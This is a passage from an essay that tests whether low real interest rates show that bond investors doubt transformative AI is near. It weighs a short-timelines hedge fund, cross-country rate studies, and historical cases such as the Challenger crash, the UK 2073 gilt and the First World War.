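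*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the fund started with a few hundred million dollars and had $1.5 billion by October 2025. By mid-2026 it managed more than $20 billion. Barchart, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports gains after fees of about 270% in the first five months of 2026 and more than 1,000% since launch. Jane Street was reportedly among the investors, so a firm that avoids long bets on interest rates may have backed short timelines through shares held by the fund.

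The fund then "nearly blew up" in late July, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. Zacks reports that it was still up 80% for the year, and blames the losses on borrowed money and on holdings that all rose and fell together. Going from a 270% gain to an 80% gain means losing about half the fund's value.

Much of the fund's growth to $20 billion must have come from later clients and the returns on their money, because an elevenfold gain on the few hundred million dollars it started with would come to only a few billion. This is Shleifer and Vishny's mechanism in reverse, in which good results attract clients' capital and let a successful believer grow much faster than by reinvesting profits, though those clients can withdraw it after a bad month.

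Believers' share of all capital has probably grown since 2023, but from a very small base. At its reported peak, the fund Situational Awareness managed $20 billion, or about 0.05% of US government debt. Estimates from central bank purchases imply that betting all of it against government bonds would have raised yields by about a quarter of a basis point. If believers start with 1% of capital and earn 30% a year while everyone else earns 7%, they need about twelve years to reach 10%, which is longer than the timelines they are betting on.

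Believers' success may not persuade bond investors, since chip and electricity companies can prosper without 30% economic growth or extinction. Believers would put direct upward pressure on bond yields if they bet their winnings against bonds, but they have little reason to do so while they expect higher returns from AI shares.

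## Checking the bond market's record on new technologies and rare shocks

The remaining doubt is whether bond investors forecast well when growth changes sharply or an event has little precedent.

### Real rates and later growth

Chow and colleagues offer the historical link between real rates and growth as evidence that bond markets are efficient. They compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the UK (from 1985), Canada (1991), Australia (1995) and the US (1999) with economic growth over the next 10 years. For the US and UK, they also looked 15 and 20 years ahead. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. Based on ten-year real rates at the end of 2022, a straight line fitted to the data predicts annual growth over the next decade of 2.6% in the US, where the rate was 1.6%, and 0.7% in the UK, where it was −0.2%. They joke that this takes the results "far too seriously".

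The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its comparison of growth and interest rates. The periods overlap, so the decade from 2000 shares nine years with the decade from 2001. Growth in the four countries also tends to rise and fall together. Populations were ageing and growing more slowly, which also affects interest rates, so the comparison cannot show that expected growth caused the higher rates.

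Because the periods overlap, they provide very little independent evidence. Up to the end of 2022, the four countries together provide about ten non-overlapping decades. At the 20-year horizon, there are only two non-overlapping periods, each from a different country.

The academic version of the argument adds forecasts that professional economists made for 89 countries. In the 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues compared changes in expected ten-year growth with changes in ten-year real rates. On average, a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in the real rate, but growth forecasts explained only 1% to 10% of the movement in rates. Chow and colleagues also planned a causal test using news about patents, but left that section of the draft unfinished.

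According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version still finds that real rates rise with expected and actual growth across countries. They list five earlier studies that found a modest or negative relationship, but those studies used shorter-term interest rates or other estimates of inflation.

The survey results support the Ramsey rule more than they support investors' foresight, because they show that bond yields move with economists' forecasts, which may be wrong. The range of the data is also narrow. The highest real rate in the four-country comparison is 5%, and extending the comparison to 30% growth would require a rate more than five times that. The main survey results exclude cases where a country's growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, because rates were noisy at such times, though the paper reports that most results hold without this exclusion. The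 evidence therefore concerns small changes in growth. The paper's literature review found essentially no evidence on how real rates respond to existential risk.

The internet boom of the 1990s is a closer test, because investors then faced a major new technology. The economics writer Matthew Klein points out that real rates rose during that boom, starting from a level above the 2026 yields he compared them with. Ten-year TIPS yielded more than 4% in early 2000, yet US growth averaged less than 2% a year over the next decade, which included the 2008 financial crisis. If those yields reflected hopes for the internet, bond investors were too optimistic, the opposite of the mistake critics suspect them of making about AI. But TIPS were new and hard to trade in 2000, so part of the high yield probably compensated investors for that.

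### The Challenger explosion and the lithium shares

Chow and colleagues also cite two cases in which share prices seemed to reveal facts that the public didn't know. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin, in *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (2003), showed that investors singled out Morton Thiokol, the maker of its booster rockets, that same day. Morton Thiokol's shares fell about 12%, while those of the other main contractors fell about 3%. A presidential commission confirmed in June that a seal in the booster had failed.

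The other case is the rise in lithium shares in 1954. Armen Alchian, an economist at the military research organisation RAND, used share prices to work out that the new hydrogen bombs contained lithium, and RAND's leadership suppressed his paper. Chow and colleagues mention a 461% rise after the announcement of the tests. But Joseph Newhard, who reconstructed the analysis in *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014), gives 461% as one producer's return for the whole of 1954. The producer's shares rose 28% in March, the month of that year's first test.

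Both results are impressive, but in each case some people already knew the answer. Thiokol's engineers had argued against the launch the night before because of the cold. Weapons scientists knew what was in the bomb, and lithium producers knew how much the government was buying. People with such knowledge also don't have to wait long to profit from it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of when transformative AI will arrive. Employees of AI companies may know about unreleased models, but they are at most months ahead of the public and still have to guess what comes after.

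### Britain's 50-year bond

In November 2021, the British government sold an inflation-linked bond that matures in March 2073. The UK Debt Management Office's *Syndicated launch of £1.1 billion of 0⅛% Index-linked Treasury Gilt 2073* (2021) gives a price of £355.95 per £100 of face value and a real yield of −2.39%. A buyer who held the bond until 2073 would lose about 70% of the money's purchasing power. Chow and colleagues cited the sale as one sign that investors did not expect explosive growth or extinction within 50 years.

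The price of such a long bond is very sensitive to its yield. At a yield of −2.4%, a bond that makes a single payment after 50 years would cost 1/0.976⁵⁰, or 3.37 times the payment. If the yield then rose to 1%, the price would fall to 1/1.01⁵⁰, or 0.61 times the payment, and the buyer would lose 82%.

Almost exactly this happened. A year later, the government sold more of the bond at a yield of −0.39% and a price of £128.52 before inflation adjustment, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Syndicated re-opening of £1.5 billion of 0⅛% Index-linked Treasury Gilt 2073* (2022). At another sale in December 2024, the yield was 1.18% and the price was £61.27 (UK Debt Management Office, 2024). By then, the original buyers had lost 83% after inflation, or 78% in cash terms. A similar bond maturing in 2049 yielded 2.17% at an auction in April 2026 (UK Debt Management Office, 2026), so long-term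 yields have probably risen further since.

A loss on this scale does not prove that the market was inefficient, since the EMH rules out only predictable errors. Few people in November 2021 foresaw the war in Ukraine or how far central banks would raise interest rates. Many people thought negative real yields were absurd, but they had thought so for years. Anyone who bet against 50-year bonds when their real yields first turned negative would have lost heavily by 2021, because a fall in the yield from zero to −2.4% more than triples the price.

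A better argument that the mistake was predictable rests on supply and demand. City A.M.'s *Investors eat up UK inflation-linked debt despite record low yield* explains that pension funds need inflation-linked bonds to cover pensions that rise with prices. The government had also just cut its planned bond sales by £58 billion, according to Euronews (2021). The price may therefore have reflected pension rules and scarcity more than anyone's forecast of the next 50 years. All of this was public, but an investor who understood it could not have known when the price would fall.

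The bond also shows how far long-term yields can move for reasons unrelated to AI. Its yield rose by 3.6 percentage points in three years, more than the 3.1 points that Cotra's timeline adds in the 2023 model. British yields were still rising in September 2026, when the ordinary 30-year yield reached about 5.9%, its highest since 1998. Xinhua's *UK 30-year government bond yield hits highest level since 1998* (2026) attributes this to energy prices, inflation and worries about public finances. Forces that can raise yields this much could also lower them enough to hide a large effect of AI.

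### Bond prices before the First World War

The historian Niall Ferguson examined a much larger shock, the First World War, in *Earning from History?* (2008), using the London prices of bonds that the European powers had issued before 1914. Owners of these bonds had much to lose from a general war. Russia's revolutionary government repudiated its debts in 1918, and inflation later made German government bonds almost worthless.

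Bond yields hardly moved after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. They rose sharply only in the last week of July, after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, and the London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July.

Writers had warned of a European war for years, so investors may have neglected public information. But investors had seen crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans pass without a war between the great powers, and may have reasonably expected the next crisis to pass too. Ferguson treats the calm in the bond market as a reason to doubt histories that present the war as the result of a long and visible build-up. We cannot tell from bond prices alone whether investors were complacent or the war was unlikely until the final weeks.

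The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is similarly hard to interpret. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), cited by Chow and colleagues, concluded from share prices in the US, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. The fact that no war followed doesn't show that the risk was small. Investors also had little reason to adjust their portfolios for a war that might leave nobody to pay them.

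### British yields and the industrial revolution

The industrial revolution is the natural comparison for transformative AI, which is defined by reference to it. The Ramsey rule implies that British investors would have demanded higher real rates if they had foreseen the growth the revolution would bring.

Long historical series show no such rise. Paul Schmelzing estimates in *Eight Centuries of Global Real Interest Rates* (2020) that real rates have fallen by 0.6 to 1.6 basis points a year since the late Middle Ages, a trend that continued through the industrial revolution. The large temporary rises in British yields came mainly from wars. Robert Barro showed in 1987 that military spending pushed up long-term British rates between the early 1700s and the First World War.

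Chow and colleagues object to using historical series of real interest rates. Inflation-linked bonds did not exist at the time, so historians have to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from ordinary yields, and they usually base the estimate on past inflation. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023, when US inflation over the previous year was 3.7% but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the next year. An estimate based on past inflation would have made the real rate one percentage point too low.

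Old government bonds also carried a risk of default. Schmelzing's real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, for instance, and the authors suspect that lenders were worried about being repaid. The authors also doubt the series for the Second World War, when it implies that lenders expected a negative real return.

These objections weaken the case that investors missed the industrial revolution, but they aren't evidence that investors foresaw it. Better data might not help much, because the expected effect is small. British growth per person rose from perhaps 0.3% a year to about 1% over several decades. With σ at 1, that would add less than one percentage point to the real rate. Yields on British government bonds, by comparison, moved between roughly 3% and more than 5% in peace and war.

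Foresight would also have made little difference to prices at the time. Most of these bonds had no maturity date, and at a yield of 4%, payments more than 50 years away make up only 14% of such a bond's value. An investor in 1770 who knew how fast Britain would grow after 1820 would have paid almost the same price as everyone else. A jump to 30% growth within ten years would be far easier to see in yields.

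### The dispute over February 2020

Readers of *AGI and the EMH* argued about whether markets reacted quickly enough to Covid-19. US shares did not begin to fall steeply until 20 February 2020, which several readers thought was far too late. A post on the EA Forum had warned about the virus on 26 January. One reader had published an article about it in Vox on 6 February and was already discussing at home what to stock up on. Some people who expected the crash bought options and made large profits.

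Defenders of the market replied that shares fell about three weeks before most of the public understood the danger. One checked the case counts and found that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases. Until then, investors could reasonably hope that governments would contain the virus. Keen forecasters were also less alarmed early on than people remembered. In a mid-January prediction tournament, only one participant thought the virus was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

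Even the reader who wrote the Vox article recalled that containment had seemed more likely than not in early February. But share prices should reflect dangers even when they have less than even odds. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, eventually fell 34% from its February peak. If investors in early February had seen a 30% chance of a pandemic that would cause a fall of that size, the index should already have been about 10% lower. Instead, it rose by about 5% between the start of the year and 19 February, when it reached a record high.

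This looks like a modest mistake. Nobody knew how much a pandemic should reduce share prices, and the index had returned to its previous peak by August.

Bond investors seem to have reacted sooner. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 1.9% to 1.5% during January 2020, at least partly because of the virus. So the episode is weaker evidence against bond markets than it would seem from the readers' argument about shares.

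A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter for a forecast about the next ten years. The kind of evidence that finally moved share prices matters more. If investors wait for equally concrete evidence of transformative AI, such as a clear acceleration in economic growth, real rates could stay low until the technology is very close.

### How to score the record

| Case | Market | Time until the outcome | Could public information have revealed a mistake? |
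|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium, 1954 | Shares | Months | No mistake |
| Challenger, 1986 | Shares | Months | No mistake |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Shares | Weeks | Probably |
| First World War | Bonds | Weeks to years | Unclear |
| UK 50-year bond | Bonds | Three years | Possibly, but not the timing |
| Internet boom | Bonds | A decade | Unclear |
| Industrial revolution | Bonds | Decades | Effect too small to detect |

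Both clear successes involve shares over short periods, whereas the argument about AI depends on bonds over decades. Chow and colleagues themselves call for tests of how well markets forecast over longer periods. Halperin nonetheless told the Mercatus Center in 2026 that markets are "pretty good at predicting the future".

The last column matters more than the size of an error. The main arguments for short AI timelines are already public, so if transformative AI arrived by the mid-2030s, it would be hard to attribute today's low rates to bad luck, unless those arguments were poor and reached the right answer by chance.

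Judging investors by famous cases also distorts their record. Suppose investors correctly give each of 20 independent disasters a 5% chance. There is a 64% chance that at least one will happen, and a historian who studied only the disasters that happened would conclude that investors had been complacent. Choosing the lithium and Challenger cases creates the opposite bias, because people remember them as market successes.

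A fair test would list public warnings made before anyone knew the outcome, including false alarms, and compare the probabilities implied by prices with how often the events occurred. We would need dozens of independent cases to tell whether investors who priced such events at 5% should have priced them at 15%, and there are perhaps two or three for bonds and new technologies.
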